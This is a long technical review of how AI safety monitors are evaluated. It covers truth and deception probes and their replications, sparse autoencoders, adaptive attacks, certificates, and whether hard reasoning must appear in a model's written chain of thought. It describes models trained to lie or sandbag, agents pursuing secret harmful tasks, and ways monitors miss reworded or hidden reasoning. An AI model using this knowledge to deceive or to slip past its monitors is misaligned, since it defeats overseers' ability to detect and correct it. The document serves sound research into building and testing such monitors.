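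Real data rarely contain such an odd feature, so the team also tried a more natural one. Each prompt now included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. With a different model, trained to follow instructions, the effect was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

In a third experiment, Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. Earlier examples in the prompt showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on companies but did well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods remained accurate, so the evidence is more mixed. The CCS result is still worrying for a lie detector, because a capable model probably represents many people's beliefs, and each person's beliefs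 can satisfy the consistency condition as well as the truth does.

Probes trained on labelled answers worked well in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the right information, but the CCS objective did not favour it.

Researchers have since tried to fix the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, but acknowledges that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a newer method, which searches for labels that are consistent and easy to predict from one another. The paper also includes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model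 linked the sun to good poetry. It could fail in the same way for a developer with an unusual definition of harm.

The most recent tests are also discouraging. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several alternatives on newer models. In one dataset, each maths problem had a correct and an incorrect solution, and one of the two, chosen at random, had extra punctuation, a different tense or a character's approval. The methods did worse when this added feature was prominent. Most methods also sorted political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

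Canavan and colleagues also varied how many of the training examples were harmful, since CCS was designed for balanced data. In one test, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe sequences of computer commands. This is closer to the data a monitor's developers would have, because harm is rare in ordinary traffic. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly.

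### Which part of CCS worked

Burns and colleagues ablated the loss by keeping the contrast pairs but replacing CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most. They applied PCA to the differences between the two activations in each pair, and it reached 70.1%. Most of the gain CCS made over the models' own answers (2.9 of 4.0 points) therefore came from the contrast pairs, not the new loss.

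PCA is not a completely neutral replacement, however. Let $a$ and $b$ be the scores of the two texts in a pair along some direction, with averages of zero. PCA looks for a direction that maximises

$$E[(a-b)^2] = E[a^2] + E[b^2] - 2E[ab].$$

This is large when the scores are far from zero and have opposite signs, which roughly matches the confidence and consistency that the CCS loss rewards. The comparison shows that the method hardly depends on this particular loss, but not that opposite answers are irrelevant.

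Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term of the loss in turn. They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and five datasets on which CCS worked well, and averaged accuracy over different random starting points:

| Dataset | Full loss | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
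| Facts about cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The confidence term accounted for most of the method's performance, even though consistency gave the method its name and motivation. Burns and colleagues included the confidence term to stop the probe from answering 50% every time. When Schouten and Bloem prevented this in other ways, the consistency term alone still averaged only 58% to 74%, so the confidence term must have had another effect.

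They found it by measuring the directions the probes had learned. On film reviews, training on confidence alone gave directions close to those along which the activations varied most, while training on consistency alone gave directions along which they hardly varied. If activations barely vary along a direction, every score is close to zero and every pair looks consistent, whatever the texts contain. The confidence term kept the probe away from these directions.

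Schouten and Bloem then changed the objective so that a pair's two scores have to cancel out relative to their size. The new version was about as accurate as CCS, and because it has an exact solution, its result no longer depends on a random starting point. In this case the ablation led to a better theory of why the method works.

### A simple threshold against a sequential test

Researchers can also ablate the rule that turns scores into an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compares a very simple monitor with monitors based on sequential hypothesis testing, which accumulate evidence as the betting tests described earlier do. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers calibrated this threshold to limit false alarms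 over a whole response or conversation. The sequential monitors also estimate how scores are distributed at each step. All the monitors received the same scores and calibration data.

On maths problems, where a wrong solution counted as unsafe, the threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the sequential monitor with a comparable guarantee. Another sequential monitor caught more at low false-alarm targets, but its false-alarm rate exceeded the 5% and 10% targets on solutions by Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. This is probably because the monitor had to estimate the distributions its guarantee depends on, and Mistral solved only 26% of the problems, which left few correct solutions to learn from.

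The simple monitors also raised alarms earlier, on average about halfway through a wrong solution. Part of this advantage may come from how Schirmer and colleagues measured delay. They averaged it only over the wrong solutions each monitor caught, so a monitor that caught extra ones late would look slower than one that missed them.

Changing the score made a much larger difference than changing the rule. The original scores came from a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning. Replacing them with Mistral's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation, cut recall at a 30% false-alarm target from above 90% to about 50%. For these tasks, a better score would therefore probably help more than a more sophisticated test. But the lowest false-alarm target in the study was 5%, so the comparison may not hold at the much lower rates needed to monitor ordinary traffic.

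### Testing the claimed mechanism

An ablation can show that a component helps without showing that it helps for the reason its designers give. One control is to train the same probe on random labels. A team might flip a coin for each topic and end up labeling every prompt about gardening or chess "harmful" and every prompt about cooking or chemistry "harmless". The team then tests the probe on new prompts about the same topics. If the probe gets 90% on the random labels and 92% on the real ones, its high score is weak evidence that the model represents harm. The random labels have to follow something that recurs, such as the topic, because no probe can predict a separate coin flip for each new prompt.

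Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues both used an even simpler control, a probe with random weights. This control is especially important for CCS because each probe is scored both ways. A probe that is right 35% of the time counts as 65% accurate, so chance performance is somewhat above 50%.

Matched harmless cases, like those in AutoMonitor-Bench, are another control. Canavan and colleagues' pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions serve the same purpose in tests of truth probes.

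Researchers can mistake a probe that detects surface words for one that detects a concept. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in their second experiment might have detected only whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself. Having Alice write "I loved it" instead of "positive" would help distinguish these explanations. For a harm monitor, a team could train a classifier on word counts alone. If it did as well as the activation probe, the test would give no evidence that the probe had detected anything beyond vocabulary.

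Some theories make claims about geometry that researchers can measure directly, as Schouten and Bloem did. A common claim is that a model represents truth along a single direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a test in which researchers train a probe on statements, such as facts about animals, then apply it to their negations. If one direction represents truth in both, the probe should still work.

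Some defences act only when a model's activations lie outside a region associated with harmless prompts. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues that these defences will miss any attack that keeps the activations inside this region, which is true almost by definition. Whether real attacks do so can be tested by comparing activations with and without the attack, at the layer the defence reads. Mitra tried this, but a later note on the paper says that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported. The argument still holds, but the paper provides no evidence about how often the problem occurs.

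### Where ablations mislead

Removing one component at a time can hide what each contributes, because components interact. If two detectors catch the same 80 attacks out of 100, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses all 80. Teams can find such overlaps by testing combinations, as in the invented table. In a milder example, the consistency term in CCS made no real difference on Amazon reviews, but on film reviews it raised accuracy from 81% to 87% and nearly eliminated the variation between random starting points.

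Recall can also be the wrong measure to compare. A conformal threshold may catch no more attacks than one an engineer picked by eye, because it is meant to limit the error rate. A fair ablation would check how often each threshold's error rate exceeds the limit. Schirmer and colleagues' simple monitor did well by that standard because it also provided a guarantee.

A monitor can also be useful even if its theory is wrong. CCS outperformed the models' own answers, though mostly not for the reasons Burns and colleagues gave. A developer could reasonably use such a monitor on the kinds of cases where it has done well in tests, but the theory would no longer be a reason to expect it to work on other kinds.

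Finally, an ablation's result may depend on the dataset. In Schirmer and colleagues' study, a sequential monitor had the highest recall on conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, but the simple thresholds did on a different collection of harmful prompts. Easy datasets are particularly uninformative. On facts about cities, the confidence term alone scored 98%, which left almost no room for the consistency term to improve the result, and the full CCS loss scored 99%.

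## Replication by other teams and on other models

A result that depends on one dataset may not hold on the next, so somebody has to repeat the study. How much a repeat adds depends on what the second team changes:

| What the second team does | Doubt it can remove | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same code on the same data | The published numbers don't match the code's output | The code itself contains a mistake |
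| Uses new data | The result depended on peculiarities of the original cases | It depends on the model |
| Uses new models | The result depended on one model | It depends on the design, such as how the team made models lie |
| Tests the same idea with a new design | The result was an artefact of the original design | It won't carry over to real use |

Changing several things at once makes a success more impressive. If the result disappears, though, the team won't know which change was responsible.

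### Why first results run high

First results are often too favourable because of data leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the monitor before the test. In the simplest form, a test case also appears in the training data, but leakage can be harder to spot. Suppose a team has 100 labelled cases and 10,000 features that are coin flips, unrelated to harm. A typical feature matches the label in about 50 cases, but the best of them will match in about 69 by chance. If the team picks that feature using all 100 cases and only then sets some aside for testing, the feature will probably score about 69% on the test cases too, although it would score about 50% on new cases.

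*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) guarded against both problems when training text classifiers on models' activations. It removed duplicate texts, including test texts that appeared in the training data, and chose features without using the test cases.

A team can also inflate its result by choosing the layer, the method of combining tokens or the threshold after seeing the test results. Preregistration, recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data, makes this harder to do unnoticed. Released code lets others see which choices the team made.

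### A deception probe, rebuilt

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe could detect deception with at least 96% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate. They trained the probe on a model's activations while the model processed statements of fact under instructions to be honest or to deceive. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving, working at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the method from its written description. They could reach 96% only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code.

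According to the description, the probe's scores are averaged over each harmless response, and the threshold is the average that 1% of responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the responses and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold lowered recall on a role-playing test to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low and would have flagged more than 1% of harmless responses. This could happen if a few short responses had high average scores, because they would contribute few tokens to the pool.

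Rerunning the released code would have produced 96% again, but without that code Cooney and colleagues could hardly have found out why their own figure was lower. The mistake doesn't affect how the probe ranks cases, so it doesn't change the original study's AUROC figures.

Cooney and colleagues then retrained the probe on each of 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it could answer, and prompted it either to answer honestly or to lie. The probe's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of its recall and the share of honest answers it does not flag, was 0.84. It tended to do better on more capable models. This is good evidence that the original finding was not specific to one model.

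The probe did much worse on models that the team had trained to lie. One of these models assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Across 13 such models, median balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.85 when the models they were built from were prompted to lie. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold.

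The probe couldn't detect this kind of lie whether or not training had produced it. When the team prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, the probe still scored only 0.50. A probe that Cooney and colleagues designed, which reads the model's activations while the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version. Its median on the trained models was 0.65, so training probably did cause that drop.

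### Detecting the instruction or the lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) raises a more basic doubt about what these probes detect. Kumar told four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model to answer factual questions either truthfully or falsely, and trained probes that reached an AUROC of at least 0.998. However, in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may have given the correct answer despite its instructions. On the two model sizes that Kumar checked, the probes did equally well on these cases and on real lies, so they had apparently learned to detect the instruction to lie. That could be useful for catching a user who tells a model to deceive others, but the probes might miss a model that lies on its own initiative.

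The probes also failed when Kumar asked the models to answer in a different style, such as a pirate's or a poet's. Across eight styles, average AUROC fell to 0.76 on the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 on the largest model, with 27 billion parameters. Kumar then trained new probes with examples of four styles and tested them on the other four. AUROC on the largest model recovered to 0.983, and Kumar concludes that narrow training data entirely explains the failure.

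The tables don't support such a strong conclusion. The new probes for the largest model read layer 34 instead of layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained without any of the styles averaged 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 at layer 27. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the change of layer, and training on varied styles added only about 0.06. Kumar acknowledges the change and says it came from reselecting the best layer during the new training, so the styled examples may also have helped by influencing that selection. Even so, a developer who copied the varied training data but kept the old layer might see a much smaller improvement.

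Kumar fixed the study's predictions before collecting data. One was that a probe trained on one kind of deception would reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on the others if a single direction in the activations represented all deception. No probe reached that threshold. On the largest model, a probe trained on factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, which means it usually gave higher deception scores to the honest answers. Because Kumar set the threshold in advance, there is little reason to suspect that it was chosen to make the hypothesis fail.

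A prediction fixed in advance can still be tested badly, though. Kumar also rejects the single direction because a probe limited to one dimension reached only 0.61 to 0.80. But that probe used the dimension along which activations varied most, which may have nothing to do with lying. Any linear probe scores cases along a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary linear probes reached 0.998 within one dataset.

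New topics are a much easier test than new kinds of deception. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) achieved a perfect AUROC on the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the researchers warn that the probes may have learned the template their examples shared. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different types of deception. The probe trained for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of 16 cases, while some types were easy for many of the probes to detect. Different kinds of deception seem to share some signal, but not enough for one narrow training set to cover them all.

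### A stronger probe on the same models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Their most elaborate probe reads six layers and every token of the last exchange. They tested it on seven kinds of model that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie and then released. Its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' own probe.

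The two tests used somewhat different questions and versions of the models, so the comparison is not exact. Part of the improvement clearly came from the probe's more elaborate design. Simple linear probes trained on the same new data, each reading one of the four deeper layers, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86. Even the best of these achieved only about half of the improvement.

The variety of the training data seems to have mattered less than its quantity. In a separate test on AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and drew them from more or fewer sources. With 15,000 examples or more, the number of sources changed average AUROC by at most 0.015, while adding examples continued to help. But a single source was too small to supply the larger training sets, so this doesn't show that one source would be enough.

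The recall figures are less encouraging. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the model's reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and tested the probe on eight kinds of model trained to lie, including one of their own. Median recall was 40% at a 2% false-alarm rate. A much simpler detector, which used only the probabilities the model gave to answering yes or no, had a median recall of 39%. Both methods had a median AUROC of about 0.91. On this test, the probe had no clear advantage over the simpler detector, despite being trained on 163,016 conversations.

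The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal unless the conversation brings it up. When they added an earlier exchange in which the model had underperformed, AUROC rose to 0.93. But the added exchange also raised AUROC for all eight kinds of model, and it put evidence of the hidden behaviour in the text. Another method of reading the same model's activations had reached 0.80 without the added exchange, so the original probe had probably missed some of the signal in them. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the failure, so it needs a separate test.

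Their experiments with agents address Kumar's worry about instructions better. The agents had an ordinary task and sometimes also a secret harmful one, and the probes had to pick out the steps from the first harmful action onwards. The best probe's AUROC on the SHADE-Arena benchmark was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. Many of the harmless steps came from agents that had the secret instruction but hadn't yet acted on it. Given the numbers of each kind of step, a probe that detected only the instruction, even perfectly, would have scored at most about 0.85 on any of the three largest agents. The best probe must therefore have detected something more, although this could include other differences between early and late steps.

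At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe also caught a larger share of one agent's harmful steps than a strong text monitor did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold using the test steps, which a developer can't do before deployment.

Later studies have supported the claim that activations contain information about lying and extended it to many more models, but they have not confirmed the original claim of very high recall at a very low false-alarm rate across different kinds of lies.

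### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's activations in terms of a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a recognisable concept. A basic version turns an activation vector $x$ into feature values $z$, then tries to reconstruct $x$ from them:

$$z = \max(0,\, W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d.$$

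Training keeps $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while pushing most entries of $z$ to zero. If one entry were active only for requests about explosives, a monitor could learn to use it from a few labelled examples, and people could understand why the monitor raised an alarm.

Some early studies found that classifiers built on these features did well. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they fitted a simple classifier to the features whose average values differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 features.

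They also avoided trying many versions of the new method and reporting only the best, which would have favoured it. They imagined a developer who already had five ordinary types of classifier, and asked whether adding sparse autoencoders would help. For each dataset, the developer would choose a method using validation data and only then measure it on the test data. With plenty of balanced data, the developer would have chosen a sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, but average AUROC was slightly lower than with the ordinary classifiers alone.

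The method gave no average improvement when one class was rare, or even when labelled examples were scarce, the condition where it should have had its best chance. Plain logistic regression did better on average when some labels were wrong and when the test data differed from the training data, for example in language. Failure across so many conditions is much stronger evidence against the method than failure on one dataset would be.

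The early results looked better partly because researchers sometimes compared autoencoder features combined over many tokens with a plain probe that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the plain probe combine tokens too, much of the apparent advantage disappeared. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cautions that this doesn't explain every disagreement, since the studies also differed in their features and classifiers.

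*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests the same question on artificial activations generated from known features, so the right answers are known. Plain probes had an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. The plain probes could learn from up to 2 million perfectly labeled activations. No developer has that much data for a rare harm, but the scarce-data experiments had already tested the other extreme.

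Sparse autoencoders used as monitors have therefore not kept their early advantage over plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out other uses, and improved autoencoders may do better. For now, a vendor selling a monitor based on them should have to show that it beats a plain probe given the same data.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a more ambitious monitor called mechanistic anomaly detection. A security camera that shows a full vault usually does so because the vault is full, but it would show the same thing if a thief had taped a photograph over the lens. An AI system could likewise give a reassuring answer for a good reason or a bad one. The monitor would first explain, in terms of the model's internal computation, why the model gives its answers on a set of trusted cases. It would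 then flag any new answer that the explanation doesn't account for, even if the answer looked normal.

The monitor is attractive because it would need no examples of harm. But nobody has a practical way to produce such explanations for a large language model, so a developer today would have to look for unusual activations instead, as Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector does.

Detecting unusual activations is a poor substitute for detecting unusual reasons for a model's behavior. That detector at first flagged safe conversations in Swahili because their activations were unfamiliar, and a model might deceive someone while its activations look ordinary. A detector of this kind doesn't do what the theory describes, so the original idea may still be right if the detector fails, and the developer can't claim the theory's support if it succeeds.

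### When the replication is at fault

A replication can also fail because the second team built the monitor badly. The best safeguard is to reproduce the original result in the original setting before changing anything. Cooney and colleagues did this by copying the released code's threshold, and they got 96%. Their lower figure is credible because they could switch between the two results by changing one step.

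Another good check is to try a stronger method on the same cases. If it succeeds, the information was available and the earlier monitor missed it. By this standard, the weak results on models trained to lie were partly due to the probes, since Hollinsworth and colleagues later ranked many of those models' lies well.

The labels may be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues examined a published dataset in which models supposedly gave wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with something harmful. They used a language model to check the answer key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the answers labelled as lies. If all of those answers were honest, a perfect lie detector would appear to have a recall of 66%.

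Models trained to lie pose a similar problem, because a model that has learned to repeat a false statement may not believe the statement is false. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One earlier model, trained to treat every user as a woman, still assumed that the user was a man 23% of the time. A lie detector may be correct not to flag such a model when it denies knowing the user's gender.

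## Tests on models that can respond to the monitor

When a developer installs a better monitor, an opponent can react to it. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack can reword the request, and a model that reasons in writing may be able to change what it writes. A labelled test set stays the same, so it overstates how well the monitor does against an opponent.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the harmful test cases, and let $A(x)$ be all the versions of case $x$ that the opponent could produce and that would still do the harm, including $x$ itself. An ordinary test counts how often the score $s(x_i)$ falls below the threshold $\tau$. An opponent who can find the lowest-scoring version gets through whenever

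$$\min_{x' \in A(x_i)} s(x') < \tau,$$

which happens at least as often. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of 100 test cases, but 60 of those 99 have some harmful version that scores below the threshold. The monitor misses 1% of cases in the ordinary test and 61% against an opponent who finds those versions.

Testers try to measure the second figure with an adaptive test, in which an opponent who knows the monitor responds to it. They can search only part of $A(x)$, so the miss rate they find is a lower limit on that figure. If their attacks fail, the monitor may be strong, or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

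### Two rounds of broken defences

Most of what researchers know about adaptive testing comes from image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by making changes too small for people to notice. By 2018 many teams had published defences, usually with high measured accuracy on altered pictures.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them made the damaging changes harder for standard attacks to find but did not remove them. Attacks designed for these seven defeated six completely and one partly. The better known of the other two, which trained the classifier on altered pictures, held up.

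By 2020, most teams tested their own defences with adaptive attacks before publishing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose 13 defences from three leading conferences and got past all of them. The inventors' own attacks had generally been too weak. A team that has spent a year building a defence has little reason to work as hard at breaking it, so passing its inventors' adaptive test is only modest evidence that a defence works.

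The rules of evaluation that came out of this work are simple:

- State beforehand what the opponent knows and what the opponent may change.
- Design an attack for the particular defence, and assume that the opponent knows how the defence works.
- Release the code so that other people can try.
- Check that the results are consistent with one another.

The last rule follows from the formula. Giving the opponent more options makes $A(x)$ larger, which can't raise the minimum score. An opponent allowed bigger changes should therefore succeed at least as often, and one allowed to change the picture without limit should always succeed. If the measured success rate falls when the limit is relaxed, the attack was poor and the test shows little about the defence.

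Researchers who re-tested published defences for language models in 2025 found much the same thing.

### A theorem as a check on test results

Some teams stopped trying to classify altered pictures correctly and tried only to detect them, which is closer to a monitor's job and looks easier. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a strong detector could be turned into a strong classifier, although a very slow one.

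Take a system that either labels a picture or raises an alarm. Suppose it labels the original picture $x$ correctly, and for every picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ it either gives the same correct label or raises an alarm. Now an opponent moves $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ and hands us the result, $z$. We can recover the correct label as follows:

1. Search all the pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$.
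2. Pick any picture for which the system raises no alarm.
3. Return the label the system gives that picture.

The search always finds a picture, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ and raises no alarm. The picture it finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the picture is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The system raised no alarm for this picture, so its label must be correct. If the detector works in this sense for 90% of pictures at distance $\varepsilon$, the slow classifier is right for at least 90% of pictures at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

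Nobody could run this search because there are far too many pictures, but it is still useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr worked out the classifier that each of a series of published detectors would imply. Most of these classifiers would have been far more robust than any known at the time. Either the detectors' developers had unknowingly solved a problem that had held up the field for years, or they had tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak.

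The second explanation is much more likely, but the theorem doesn't prove it. Robust classifiers may exist but all be slow, in which case a detector could be as good as its inventors claimed. The argument also requires a measure of distance and a correct label that stays the same within a given distance of the input, and neither is easy to define for a request in ordinary language. Still, a reviewer can make this check in an afternoon, without building an attack, and use it to decide which results most need an adaptive test.

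### A true certificate for too few changes

A certificate is a proof that covers every change of a given kind, so it doesn't require a search for attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed a well-known certification method, randomised smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The developer makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

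Suppose this label comes up with probability $p$. If an opponent moves the original picture by a distance $r$, the probability is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half, and so the label can't change, as long as

$$r < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 90\%$, the certified radius $R$ is about 0.64. The developer has to estimate $p$ from samples, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty. It holds even against opponents who know everything about the classifier.

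What does a radius of 0.64 cover? A standard colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole picture by a single level out of 255, which nobody would notice, moves it by

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{255} \approx 1.52.$$

That is more than twice the certified radius. Changing one pixel from black to white is a change of about 1.73, which is also more than twice the radius. The classifier may well handle both changes correctly, but it is not guaranteed to. If an opponent can crop, rotate or relight the picture, the opponent's set $A(x)$ lies mostly outside the certified region.

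A certificate for a text monitor could have the same defect. Proving that no change of up to three words gets a harmful request past the monitor would be an achievement, but a person can rewrite the whole request. Buyers should ask which changes a certificate covers and whether an opponent has any reason to keep to those changes.

### Why hard reasoning should appear in writing

When the opponent is the monitored model, $A(x)$ contains the ways it could do the same harm while writing something else. There is a theoretical argument that this set is small for difficult tasks. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning, but warned that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

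A transformer, the design behind most language models, computes each token by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can reach the lower ones only through a token the model has written. A long chain of steps that each depend on the one before must therefore go through the text at some point.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. They break the model's computation into elementary operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds, with four sums in the first, two in the second and one in the third. The depth of a computation $f$ is the number of rounds in the shallowest circuit that performs it:

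$$\text{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{Length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute $f$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. Without the limit on size, an enormous lookup table could make almost anything look shallow. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point, such as a written token, and the next.

Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but the depth of any working circuit is an upper limit on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits of 4,490 rounds for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models they analysed and 11,662 for the largest. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth, so ordinary growth in model size adds depth slowly. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 rounds to the larger model's limit. By contrast,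 every additional token can add rounds in a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each token to the next.

The mathematics limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing them out. To conclude that a monitor will catch harmful plans, we also need to know that those plans take more steps than the limit and that the text will reveal them. Complexity theory is of limited help with the first condition. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve certain planning problems, but these results concern problems that grow without limit and don't establish how many steps it takes to plan a particular act of sabotage. Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the deception-probe replication, asked specialists in circuit complexity about this. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that their shared view so far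 is that a depth limit helps significantly only if it is very low.

### What counts as readable

The depth also depends on a judgement about which points in the computation people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows this for DiffusionGemma, which drafts text and revises it over as many as 48 steps. The upper limit on its depth is 1.1 times that of the comparable ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate drafts count as readable, and 28.6 times if they don't. The second figure falls to roughly a third at the 12 to 16 steps DiffusionGemma normally takes.

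Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule. A point counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce its outputs by imitating material that people can understand, and developers have since neither added new kinds of output nor made the tokens represent a different kind of data. Developers can apply this rule before training a model, so it can help them decide what to build.

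The rule deliberately ignores ordinary later training, so the calculated depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the reasoning text illegible. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure alongside tests of monitoring, not in place of them. The measure has the same limitation as the smoothing certificate, since a low depth can be correct for a model whose text no longer helps a monitor.

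This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model's reported change to a looped transformer, in which a group of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes the next token. Each pass is a hidden step that adds depth without adding text. Astra still writes a chain of thought, although Kahn's account can give the impression that such a model writes nothing before its final answer.

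Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the architecture has not changed the theoretical argument much, because a 32-layer model that loops twice is about as deep as a 64-layer model that doesn't loop. Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, objected that the number of loops might be set low for now and easy to increase. Several of the experts Kahn cites were more worried about the precedent for other companies than about Astra.

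### Reasoning without writing

Researchers can measure how much a model can do without written reasoning by forbidding it to write any. They express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated that the best models in June 2026 had a horizon of just over 3 minutes, with a doubling time of about 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691).

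Astra seems to be well above this trend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. This 8.6-fold increase is about 3.1 doublings, which would have taken more than three years at the rate in *Think Fast*. The institute cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate Astra's figure, and the two studies may not have used comparable tasks. However, Astra would be on trend only if most of the increase were an artefact.

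Models may get better at using the steps they have, which could explain how the horizon can grow so much when the depth has hardly changed. A person who has memorised many chess positions sees at a glance what a beginner has to work out move by move. But the depth may matter more than Pachocki's statement suggests. The discussion of Astra's recurrent architecture cites a tentative estimate, from experiments on open-weight models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the horizon. On that estimate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six. Loops probably add less than separate layers do, and the estimate has several confounders, so this is only a reason to doubt that the effect of doubling the depth is negligible.

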